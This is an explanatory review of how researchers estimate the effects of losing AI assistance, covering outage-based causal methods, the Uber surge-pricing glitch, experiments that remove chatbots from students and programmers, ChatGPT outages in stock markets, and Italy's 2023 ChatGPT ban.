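In an office where people normally use AI for 40% of decisions, an outage cuts that to 10%, and the overall error rate rises from 12% to 15%. The 3-point rise is averaged over all decisions, but only 30% of them lose assistance. Losing assistance therefore makes errors 10 percentage points more likely in those decisions (3 ÷ 0.30).

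The remaining 10% might be people who switched to another provider. Researchers who looked only at the failed provider's logs would have seen use fall from 40% to zero, so they would have divided by 0.40 and got 7.5 points.

This method assumes that the outage doesn't affect people who weren't using AI. Suppose colleagues who had lost their tool kept asking these people for help, and the error rate of the people helping rose by 1 point. That would account for 0.6 of the 3 points, because 60% of decisions were unassisted all along. Dividing the other 2.4 points by 0.30 would give an effect of 8 points instead of 10.

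Small disturbances distort the estimate more when an outage hardly changes how much people use AI. An unrelated rise of 0.3 points in the error rate adds 1 point to the estimate if use falls by 30 points, but 10 points if use falls by only 3, as might happen in a partial outage.

The 10-point estimate also applies only to decisions that lost assistance because of the outage, not to decisions by people who found a substitute or never wanted AI. Like any outage effect, it includes the effect of dependence on AI, so it does not measure the benefit of adopting AI.

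### Rollouts whose effects change over time

Researchers can also use difference-in-differences in a staggered rollout, with the groups still waiting for the system as the comparison. Later in the rollout, the estimate can be biased if a group that already has the system serves as the comparison for one that is just getting it. This isn't a problem if the system has its full effect at once, but people often need time to learn how to use a tool.

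In this example, the tool cuts errors by 2 points in the first quarter of use and by 6 points in the second, and nothing else changes.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office A, tool from quarter 2 | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| Office B, tool from quarter 3 | 20% | 20% | 18% |

Between the first and second quarters, errors fall by 2 points in office A and do not change in office B, which is still waiting for the tool. Comparing the two offices gives the correct estimate that the tool cut errors by 2 points. Between the second and third quarters, errors fall by 2 points in office B, which has just received the tool, and by 4 points in office A, whose staff are getting better at using it. With office A as the comparison, the tool seems to have raised errors in office B by 2 points, even though it lowered them.

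A common regression gives each office and each quarter its own baseline and estimates one overall effect. This mixes the two kinds of comparison and can make a useful tool look weak or even harmful. Analysts can fix this by comparing each group only with groups still waiting for the tool, and by reporting the effect separately for the first quarter of use, the second, and so on. Once the last group has the tool, no group is left to compare with, so the longest-term effects are the hardest to measure.

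Outages have a milder version of the same problem. If people are still catching up two days after an outage, those days make poor comparison days. Wu avoids this by comparing each outage only with days before it.

### How many decisions a study needs

To detect a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂, a study needs roughly this many decisions in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

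The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 80% power (the chance of finding the difference if it is real) and 5% significance (the chance of reporting a difference if there is none).

Finding a rise from 12% to 25% takes about 140 decisions with the system and 140 without it. Finding a rise from 12% to 14% takes about 4,400 of each. The number grows quickly as the difference shrinks because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. A small study that finds no effect may therefore have missed one that matters a great deal to the people affected.

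These figures assume that each decision is independent of the others. Decisions made during one outage are not, because they share the same staff, the same backlog and whatever else was unusual that day. If m decisions come from one outage, they are worth only about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ measures how alike decisions in the same outage are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Even a small ρ makes a big difference. At 0.05, 140 decisions from a single outage are worth about 18 independent ones, while 140 decisions spread evenly over ten outages are worth about 85. However many decisions people make in one outage, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ, or 20 in this case.

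With the same ρ, an office that makes 50 decisions in a typical outage would need about ten outages, and as many comparison periods, to detect a rise from 12% to 25%. To detect a rise from 12% to 14%, it would need about 300 outages, and every one would have to be a fair test. Anthropic had roughly that many outages in the 22 months of Wu's registry.

Careful studies allow for this by treating a whole day or week as the unit when they calculate their margins of error. Wu groups the daily data by week, which leaves 62 weeks with outages. A study of one outage has one such unit, even if it covers a million decisions.

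### Uber's New Year's Eve without surge pricing

*The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, studies an outage of Uber's pricing algorithm, which sets fares without human review. When too few drivers are free, the algorithm multiplies the standard fare to discourage some riders and attract more drivers. It broke down across New York City from 1:24 to 1:50 a.m. on New Year's Eve 2014, one of the busiest nights of the year. Near Madison Square Garden, where the data come from, the multiplier fell from 2.7 to 1.

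Accounts differ on how many requests then went unfulfilled. In the paper's abstract, Hall and colleagues write that the share rose to 25%. CBS News' *Uber defends surge pricing with NYC case study* reported that the share of requests completed fell to under 25%, which would mean that more than 75% went unfulfilled.

The body of the paper supports CBS News. It says that most riders "were left without a ride at all", which can't be true if three quarters of requests ended in a ride. It also says that few rides were completed. But CBS News reports that requests doubled during the outage, so if 75% of them had succeeded, Uber would have provided at least one and a half times as many rides as before. The abstract seems to have mixed up the share of requests completed and the share unfulfilled.

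This outage does fairly well on timing. Hall and colleagues say the glitch happened "for seemingly random reasons", though they don't name the cause, and on such a busy night it could well have been overload. But the fare was about 2.7 times the standard rate both before and after the outage, which suggests that demand was high throughout. Comparing those 26 minutes with the minutes around them is therefore much fairer than comparing them with an ordinary night.

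The second condition is more doubtful. The same fault stopped Uber from collecting data on how many drivers were available. Hall and colleagues think drivers probably left when the fare dropped, but they can't show it. If the fault also interfered with matching riders to drivers, some of the failed requests were not caused by the price.

The outage also drew extra ride requests. Some came from people who would otherwise have walked or taken the subway, which is a genuine effect of the lower fare. Others may have come from people who had been waiting for the price to fall. A permanent fixed fare would not produce that rush, so the outage probably exaggerates how badly such a fare would work.

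When surge pricing failed, Uber fell back on a fixed price at the standard rate. By the measures Hall and colleagues use, this did much worse than the algorithm. Expected waits rose to eight minutes, compared with an average of 2.6 minutes after a sold-out concert the following March, when surge pricing was working. But the few riders who got a car paid far less, so a city that cared most about affordable fares might judge the result differently from Uber, which employed two of the three authors.

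All the requests came from one outage on one night, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The comparison is also with a price that ignored demand completely, so it provides no evidence on whether a manager who set a flat double fare at midnight would have kept most riders moving.

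## Experiments that take AI assistance away

Unlike an outage such as Uber's, an experiment can separate dependence on a system from the benefit of adopting it by comparing people who have just lost AI with people who never had it.

### A promised ChatGPT that failed

In a 2026 laboratory experiment, researchers randomly divided 71 undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest into three groups. One group worked without AI and another had ChatGPT throughout. The researchers promised ChatGPT to the third group, then staged a computer fault that made it unavailable. All the students did timed verbal, maths and writing tasks based on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school.

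Students who had ChatGPT throughout did better at maths, but the three groups did about equally well on the verbal tasks. Students who expected ChatGPT and lost it wrote less and took longer than those who never expected it. The researchers then offered students a chance to improve their answers with an "advanced AI model" that in fact gave wrong answers. The students who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to accept them.

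These results are preliminary, and each group had only about 24 students. With groups that small, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is large. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect on the verbal tasks. The differences that did reach significance are probably overestimates, because only large observed differences reach significance in a small study.

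The random split should have given the groups similar writing skills and similar habits of using AI, so deskilling can't explain the gap in writing. Students who lost access to AI may have been annoyed, wasted time trying to get it to work, or planned their essays around using it. Shorter essays also aren't necessarily worse.

The wrong answers they accepted are more worrying. If people trust AI too readily just after getting it back, an outage keeps causing errors after it ends, and a study that stops counting when service returns will miss them. But students who had struggled without ChatGPT may instead have had less confidence in their own answers, and replacing those answers would have been sensible if the new model had been reliable.

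### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. About half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for a few minutes. It already had the solution to each fraction problem, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone did three final problems unaided. The session took about 15 minutes.

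The table gives results for those final problems:

| | People analysed | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but almost anyone could solve three with AI. They therefore excluded 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more people who were weak at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they chose whom to exclude using a short test given before anyone had AI, and the gap fell to 6 points (confidence interval roughly 1 to 12). The difference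 in skipping in that experiment was small enough to be chance.

Some of the gap reflects lower effort, because a skipped problem counted as wrong. In the second experiment, people who had lost AI correctly answered about 79% of the problems they tried, and the others about 83%. Liu and colleagues also told participants that their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they lost no money by skipping. People at work may give up less often, because an insurance clerk who skipped every tenth claim, for example, would soon get complaints.

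Missed practice probably explains some of the rest. The people without AI had just worked through eleven similar problems by hand, and one of the three final problems was an exact repeat. They succeeded about as often as on the easier test at the start, which suggests they had improved. Liu and colleagues write that AI impairs unaided performance, but their results could also mean that AI users missed a chance to get better.

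How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people who never had AI.

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't show that asking for hints is harmless. The 12% who said they had ignored the AI solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Neither group had help from AI, so the difference must come from chance or from the kind of person who ignores an AI that offers answers. People who ask for hints may also be unusual. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem, because people also decided for themselves whether to ask for AI help with logic puzzles. Those who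 had asked later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

A 2025 school trial by Bastani and colleagues gives better evidence because the researchers decided what kind of help students got. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), high-school students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better in maths practice than students without it, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version designed to guide students through the work largely avoided this harm.

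### Learning to code with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial for Anthropic to test whether AI interferes with programmers' learning of a new tool on the job. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

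The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Still, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

The largest gap was on questions about debugging. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think that solving these errors themselves taught people how the library worked. Programmers would also need to debug if AI-written code broke while the AI was down.

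Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Four people had it write all their code. They took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Another four kept asking it to fix or check their code, and they took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as people without AI. As in the fractions experiment, people chose their own approach, and the groups were very small.

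Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The AI group did worse at every level of experience, so years of programming did not seem to protect people learning something new.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping AI out of the comparison group. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could check for AI use by recording screens.

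Other experiments found that people did as well or better after using AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Students who had used AI did better on a test taken without it and were still somewhat ahead a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

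The type of task may explain why AI helped these students but hurt Shen and Tamkin's programmers. Contractor and Reyes found that AI users spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, which helps if the test is about the topic. A programmer learns much of a library by writing and fixing code, so handing that work to AI takes away more of the learning.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports a larger experiment, in which 1,174 adults in Argentina worked on a business problem and then answered questions about it without AI. People who had used AI on the problem did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. But the questions were about a problem they had just solved, often with a good AI answer in front of them. The experiment doesn't show how they would have handled a new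 problem alone, as they would have to during an outage at work.

### Four days without language models

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to avoid them for four working days. The participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and gave interviews afterwards. Oh and colleagues call them knowledge workers, but six were students.

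Participants put tasks off, accepted lower standards, and underestimated how long work would take. One stopped polishing English emails to a professor. Some avoided asking people for help because they didn't want to be a burden, although two found human help more useful than AI. Participants also said they understood their work better without AI and that it felt more like their own.

Such accounts can help researchers interpret an outage. Work records may show that staff finished fewer tasks, but not whether they were struggling or had decided to wait for the AI to come back. The records may also miss a fall in standards. One participant said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week, the same reluctance that spoiled METR's second trial.

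Diaries can't show how much worse the work was, or whether anyone had lost skill. All ten participants said that AI had held back their skills, but they couldn't know how skilled they would have been without it. In addition, Oh and colleagues had chosen them partly because their questionnaire scores indicated dependence on AI. The researchers see most of the difficulties as signs that people had organised their work around AI, not as evidence of lost skill. Participants had also agreed to the four days in advance, so their diaries show little about the shock of an unexpected failure.

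People can also be wrong about how well they do alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players who had AI help in a board game did better with it, but had no reliable advantage over other players once it was gone. They still rated their unaided play as more successful than the other players rated theirs. A survey after an outage could therefore overstate how capable staff are without AI.

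### Surprise, effort or lost skill

None of these results should be called deskilling, which takes long disuse according to *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is too short to cause it, and the programmers in the Trio trial had no skill with Trio to lose. They failed to learn something, which can do just as much harm in an outage but takes teaching as well as practice to fix.

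Surprise best explains the results of the students who lost the promised ChatGPT, but it probably matters less in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Their paper says the AI disappeared "without warning", but the instructions told participants that ChatGPT would be missing for some problems, though not when. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder than before.

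If that is right, the effect might wear off after a few problems, or it might build up over months of daily use. Three problems given immediately after the AI is removed can't show which. A better test would last an hour and include a second session the next day. If participants stopped skipping problems within minutes, that would suggest surprise or a brief loss of patience, while mistakes that faded only with practice would suggest that they had learned less while using the AI.

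Longer studies are rare and harder to interpret. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues. Participants were more accurate while they had AI, but their accuracy on new items right after using it fell from week to week. The decline is consistent with growing dependence on AI, but the items could also have become harder or the participants bored.

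*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers had to infer AI use from patterns in practice records. Users whose records suggested that AI was doing the work improved more slowly, except for those who had qualified for elite contests. Expertise may protect strong programmers from harm, or people who let AI do their practice may never qualify. The paper favours the second explanation, which is a selection effect.

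There is little direct evidence on trained professionals. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds that the field evidence for lost skill rests mainly on one disputed study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), cancer-care staff say they have become less sharp at planning radiation treatment by hand. The researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI during a workshop, but this provides only anecdotal evidence.

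The findings of the short experiments apply unevenly to professionals. A sudden AI failure could disorient an experienced doctor just as it could a student, even without any loss of skill. But the doctor is much less likely to give up on a patient than an online volunteer is to skip a fraction problem, and has years of unaided practice to draw on. A younger colleague who trained with the AI may have no such practice, and is more like the programmers who had the assistant write their code. A hospital that averages results across both groups of doctors could find a modest outage effect and miss a serious one among its newest staff.

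## ChatGPT outages and financial markets

Investors who lose access to AI have real money at stake, unlike volunteers who skip a fraction problem. Researchers can also match trading closely to outages, because OpenAI publishes when each ChatGPT outage began and ended, and the New York Stock Exchange's Trade and Quote database records the time of trades in US shares to the millisecond. They can compare trading in thousands of companies' shares during an outage with trading in the same shares at the same time on earlier days.

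The stock market probably didn't cause most of these outages. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) used OpenAI's reports to identify the causes of 11 of 21 outages. The causes included software bugs, unstable databases and a power failure at a data centre, none with an obvious link to share prices. Heavy use on days of dramatic financial news may still have caused some of the other ten.

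### A fall in trading after half an hour

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied eight major ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours and averaged roughly two hours. Trading volume fell while ChatGPT was down. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts the fall at about 10% of average volume, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at about 6%. Both articles are from Singapore Management University, where the research was done. With only eight outages, either figure would be uncertain.

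According to Chong, trading volume dropped markedly only about 30 minutes into an outage. Investors had therefore probably been using ChatGPT for research before deciding, because trading would have fallen at once if they had been placing orders through it. That fits a survey of 2,175 retail investors (people who invest their own money) by Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in which nearly half used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret data.

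Trading volume fell more for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, when investors had the most to read. It also fell more for companies with many shares held by institutions that trade often. Chong adds that professional investors cut their trading more than retail investors did.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao infer that many of the missing trades were well-informed, because both price impact (the amount by which an order moves the price) and the variance of returns fell during the outages. Share dealers lose money to customers who know more than they do, so they raise their prices when someone who may know something starts buying. If well-informed investors stop trading, dealers have less reason to do this, and each order moves the price less. Prices should also vary less from minute to minute, because less new information is reaching the market.

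In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) also looked at the long run, using the fall in each company's trading volume during outages to measure how much its investors relied on AI. Companies with more AI-assisted trading had share prices that reflected more information about them. This is weaker evidence than the outage comparison, because companies that attract ChatGPT users may differ from others in many ways.

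The evidence from price impact is also inconclusive, because price impact and variance would fall even if the missing trades had been mistakes that many investors made at the same time.

### Do ChatGPT users trade alike?

He's paper argues that such shared mistakes occur. It covers 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024, totaling 2,120 minutes of trading time, and compares each five-minute interval with the same interval on the previous five trading days. The database doesn't label retail trades, but many can be identified by their prices, because brokers often fill retail customers' orders away from the exchange at a fraction of a cent better than the market price. During outages, retail volume fell by 5.6% and the number of retail trades by 6.3%.

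A placebo test on the day before each outage also showed falls in volume and the number of trades, though chance could explain them. The t-statistics were −1.34 for volume and −1.64 for the number of trades, compared with −2.30 and −2.40 for the real outages. A value beyond about −2 usually counts as significant. Placebo results closer to zero would have made the outage results more convincing.

Some of the evidence that ChatGPT makes investors trade alike comes from share prices. A single common pattern accounted for 20.8% of the variation in five-minute returns within an industry on comparison days, but 14.1% during outages. Across the whole market, the figure fell from 17.0% to 11.4%. Volatility, the size of price swings, also fell during outages, by 12.1% for the part specific to each company and by 27.5% for the part common to the whole market.

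These market-wide changes seem too large for ChatGPT to explain. A tool whose loss removes about 6% of retail trades is unlikely to be responsible for more than a quarter of the market's common movement. The sample has 1.56 million observations, but they cover only 21 outages.

Unusual comparison days could easily produce such a result. One outage covered the last 199 minutes of trading on 20 March 2023, nearly a tenth of the total outage time. The comparison days were 13, 14, 16 and 17 March, in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when fear of a banking crisis was moving the whole market. Shares may well have been calmer on 20 March for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

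Retail orders provide a more direct test. If ChatGPT pushes its users in the same direction, their orders should be more lopsided toward buying or selling when it is working. He found no significant difference. The balance between buying and selling did vary more from one interval to the next during outages, which he attributes to investors thinking more independently. Some of the increase could simply reflect fewer orders, since the balance of 61 coin tosses varies a little more than the balance of 65.

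Investors' trades provide better evidence of a shared influence. Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research by Chang, Dong, Martin and Zhou, who compared trades with the sentiment that AI drew from information about companies. Retail investors began trading in line with this sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, but the alignment fell away during outages. Following the same signal makes investors trade more alike, but also better if the signal is good.

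### What happened to prices afterwards

Prices in the few days after a trade can help separate good trades from mistakes. When investors sell, the price should stay down if they have learned something bad about the company and recover if they have overreacted.

On comparison days in He's data, prices fell slightly further in the 15 minutes after heavy retail selling, then rose over three to five days, so many sellers would have done better to wait. During outages, the later rise seems to disappear, which suggests that people made better selling decisions without ChatGPT. But this difference was significant only at the looser 10% level, and it was no longer significant by the fifth day.

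Losing ChatGPT may have improved retail investors' selling but harmed their buying. The March 2026 paper reports no significant change in buying, but a table that the author presented at a conference in June shows that shares investors bought during outages did significantly worse over three days than shares they bought when ChatGPT was working. This was the only significant buying result among seven time horizons, so it may be chance.

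*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* uses a different measure, the variance ratio, to find out whether prices take in news more slowly during outages. For two successive time steps, the ratio is

variance ratio = variance of two-step returns / (2 × variance of one-step returns) = 1 + r

where r is the correlation between one return and the next. If a share takes in news at once, its next move is unpredictable, so r is 0 and the ratio is 1. If the price creeps towards its new level, rises tend to follow rises and the ratio is above 1. If the price overshoots and comes back, the ratio is below 1.

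*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that variance ratios rise temporarily during outages and concludes that prices adjust more slowly. This conclusion follows if the ratio starts at 1 or above. A rise from 0.9 to 1 would mean that prices had stopped overshooting, as He's account predicts.

All these results may understate the effect of AI because investors can switch tools during an outage. Lee quotes Cheng Qiang, who co-wrote the first outage study, as saying that large financial institutions usually have several AI tools. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic (2026) address this by studying outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes how they separate severe outages at one provider from outages at several, and focus on outages that coincide with company news and last beyond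 the close of trading. If AI helps prices reflect news, the reaction to news should change most when several providers fail together.

### Share prices during Italy's ban

A much longer interruption began on 31 March 2023, when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data. Access returned on 28 April. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared 228 Italian companies with 228 similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Italian companies in the industries most exposed to AI, such as information and professional services, lost about 9% of their value relative to their European counterparts. Smaller and younger companies also did worse than larger and older ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

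A month without ChatGPT can't plausibly have made these companies worth 9% less. If a company is valued at 15 years' profit, losing a whole month's profit, or one month in 180, would reduce its value by only about 0.6%. Investors may have feared a longer ban or further regulation. In that case the shares should have recovered when ChatGPT returned, but the researchers saw no notable rebound in the following two months. They suggest that investors remained worried about regulation. Something else may instead have hurt these companies that month. The calculation gives large companies more weight, so a bad month at one or two of them could have changed the result substantially.

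These share prices reflect what investors expected AI to do for companies' profits, and are weak evidence of how well the investors themselves were deciding. Financial analysts offer a better test of judgement, because researchers can compare their forecasts with the profits that companies later report. The published version of *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies. Software that detects AI-written text suggested that the Italian analysts had used less AI. The ban also made forecasts less accurate.

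This is the clearest sign in the market research that losing AI made people's judgements worse. But accuracy can be measured only for analysts who issued forecasts, so part of the change could come from who kept forecasting. Bertomeu and colleagues also note that some analysts could get around the ban with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Many programmers did this. If analysts did too, the measured effect would be too small. The effect also includes any dependence on AI that analysts had already developed.

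Italy's ChatGPT ban widened bid-ask spreads there, while ChatGPT outages narrowed them in the US. The spread is the gap between the price at which investors can buy a share and the lower price at which they can sell it. One explanation is that the ban left foreign investors with an advantage over Italians, while an outage takes the tool from everyone. Dealers widen spreads when they fear that some customers know more than others. However, spreads widened less for Italian companies with more foreign shareholders, which weakens this explanation.

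### Better informed and more alike

AI could improve each investor's judgement and still make investors less accurate as a group. Suppose 100 investors estimate what a share is worth, and the price settles at the average of their estimates. Without AI, each is typically wrong by $10, but their mistakes are independent and mostly cancel out, so the average is typically wrong by only $1 (10 ÷ √100).

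With AI, each investor is typically wrong by only $8, but they all share part of that error because they use the same tool. The shared part doesn't cancel out in the average, so if it is typically $6, the average is also wrong by about $6. The price has therefore become much less accurate even though each investor is better informed. In a real market, investors who don't use the tool could profit by betting against the mistake, which would reduce it.

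In the theory in *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, prices first become more accurate as more people adopt AI, because investors know more, and then less accurate, because their mistakes are more alike. The paper estimates that the gains in accuracy for the companies most exposed to ChatGPT peaked about 10.5 months after its launch, or around October 2023.

All eight outages in Cheng, Lin and Zhao's study came before that peak, which might explain why their conclusions are more favourable than those of He, whose outages run to the end of 2024. But at least nine of the later study's 21 outages also came before the peak. A simple test would be to split those 21 outages at October 2023. If timing explains the difference, signs of overreaction should be stronger in the second group.

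Most of the measures cannot choose between the two accounts:

| | Expected in an outage if ChatGPT had been informing investors | Expected if it had been spreading shared mistakes | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price impact | Falls | Falls | Fell |
| Volatility | Falls | Falls | Fell |
| Lopsidedness of retail orders | Could go either way | Falls | No significant change |
| Price reversals after retail trades | Could go either way | Become rarer | Weak evidence for selling, none for buying |

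Other evidence fits the view that AI informs investors. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) used records of real conversations with an AI service and found that its use was associated with more informed trading and lower liquidity, meaning that shares were harder to trade without moving the price. The narrower spreads during outages, which He presents as evidence that ChatGPT harms the market, could therefore be a side effect of informed investors leaving.

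The two accounts may also describe different shares. Trading fell most for companies with fresh news, where ChatGPT has something useful to summarise. The signs of overreaction were weaker for companies with a lot of recent news, and He suggests ChatGPT gives users more varied answers when it has more information to draw on. ChatGPT might help investors understand a long earnings report but lead them all to the same guess about a company with little news.

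AI may make investors' views more alike when they use the same model, but less alike when they use different ones. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, gave six leading models the same news headlines. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models rated the news as good for the next day's share price and two rated it as bad. Shares on which the models' ratings differed more tended to earn less over the rest of the week, and this pattern was 67% weaker during ChatGPT outages.

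ChatGPT could lead investors to make the same mistakes, but the outage studies provide weaker evidence of this than they do that investors use ChatGPT to process information.

### Why less trading does not mean worse decisions

The stock market outage studies measure the combined trades of many people, most of whom may not have been using AI at all. None of the studies links an individual investor's question to ChatGPT with a later trade and its profit or loss. A fall in volume during an outage shows that some investors relied on ChatGPT enough to trade less without it, but not whether the trades they gave up would have made money.

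Some of those trades may have been bad, since many retail investors trade too much. Investors may only have postponed others. *Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots* (2024) shows in a mathematical model that volume also depends on disagreement. People trade more when they interpret the same news differently, so volume can fall because they have come to agree, whether or not they are right.

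Blockchains let researchers see more, because each trade carries the address of the account that made it. Wu's study of AI outages found that people released fewer new trading bots during outages, but that bots already in use kept working. Trades that profit from price differences between exchanges ran at 99% of their usual rate (confidence interval from 96% to 102%). The same developers also released about as many contracts unrelated to trading as usual. They seem to have needed AI to write trading software, but not to run it. A study of total trading volume would have found no change and could have concluded that these traders didn't use AI. The records don't show whether the delayed bots would have been any good.

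Investment returns come closer to measuring decision quality. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2–4% a year more than those that did not, after adjusting for factors such as risk, while other kinds of funds did not benefit. But funds chose whether to adopt it, and much of the advantage came from those with skilled AI staff. Research on Italy's ban avoids that problem, because investors there did not choose to lose ChatGPT. According to He's summary, Even-Tov and colleagues (2025) found that during the ban investors' portfolios became more volatile and their holdings became more likely to rise and fall together, but their adjusted returns did not change. ChatGPT may have been helping them spread their risks but not pick better shares.

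A better study would combine records of each investor's AI use with their trades and later returns. It would also need records of the trades they considered but didn't make. Researchers could then use later prices to work out how those trades would have turned out, so selective labels would be less of a problem than in courts or child protection.

Brokers may soon hold such records. In eToro's 2025 survey of 1,000 American retail investors, *US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools*, 30% said they used AI tools to choose or change their investments, up 75% in a year. PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* reports that brokers have begun to connect AI assistants to customers' accounts. Scalable Capital's customers can now arrange trades through an assistant, though they must confirm each one. An outage would interrupt these customers' orders as well as their research, so trading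 could fall at once instead of after half an hour.

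## Students and programmers who lost access

Trading records rarely show which investors used ChatGPT. Homework is easier to study because researchers can give ChatGPT the same question and compare its answer with the student's. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) did this for 113 students on two programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. The students learned Python largely through weekly assignments, with 55 questions in one course and 65 in the other. They had three days for each assignment and could submit code as often as they liked. They saw their grade after every attempt, and only the last attempt counted.

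### From an outage to a grade

For each question, Lehmann and colleagues measured how long ChatGPT was down between a student's first and last submission. If a student made the first submission at 9:00 and the last at 11:00, and ChatGPT was down from 9:30 to 10:00, the overlap was 30 minutes.

They then estimated how much students had relied on ChatGPT. They had the model behind it answer each question 50 times and recorded how closely a student's final code matched the most similar of those answers, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.42. Correct answers to a simple question often look alike, so a student who never used ChatGPT would still score above zero.

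The outcome is the grade for each question, also from 0 to 1. Lehmann and colleagues separate the effect of the current question's similarity from that of the total similarity across all earlier questions. The first effect should show whether ChatGPT helps with the current question, and the second whether past reliance on it leaves a student worse prepared. Outages serve as an instrumental variable for both because downtime during the current question changes current use, and downtime during earlier questions changes past use.

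The table shows how much the grade changes for each extra point of similarity, with standard errors in brackets. The ordinary regression adjusts for differences between students and between questions but does not use the outages.

| | Ordinary regression | Using outages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Similarity on the current question | +0.18 (0.05) | −0.35 (0.56) |
| Total similarity on earlier questions | −0.02 (0.00) | −0.06 (0.02) |

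The gain of 0.18 doesn't show that ChatGPT helped, because correct answers tend to resemble ChatGPT's no matter who wrote them. An estimate based on the outages should avoid this problem, but it is too imprecise to be useful. Its confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to +0.7, which is wider than the whole grading scale.

The effect adds up over many questions. If a student's answers were 0.1 closer to ChatGPT's on each of 30 earlier questions, the grade on the next question would be 0.06 lower according to the ordinary regression and 0.18 lower according to the outage estimate. That is a big loss on assignments where the average grade was 0.95.

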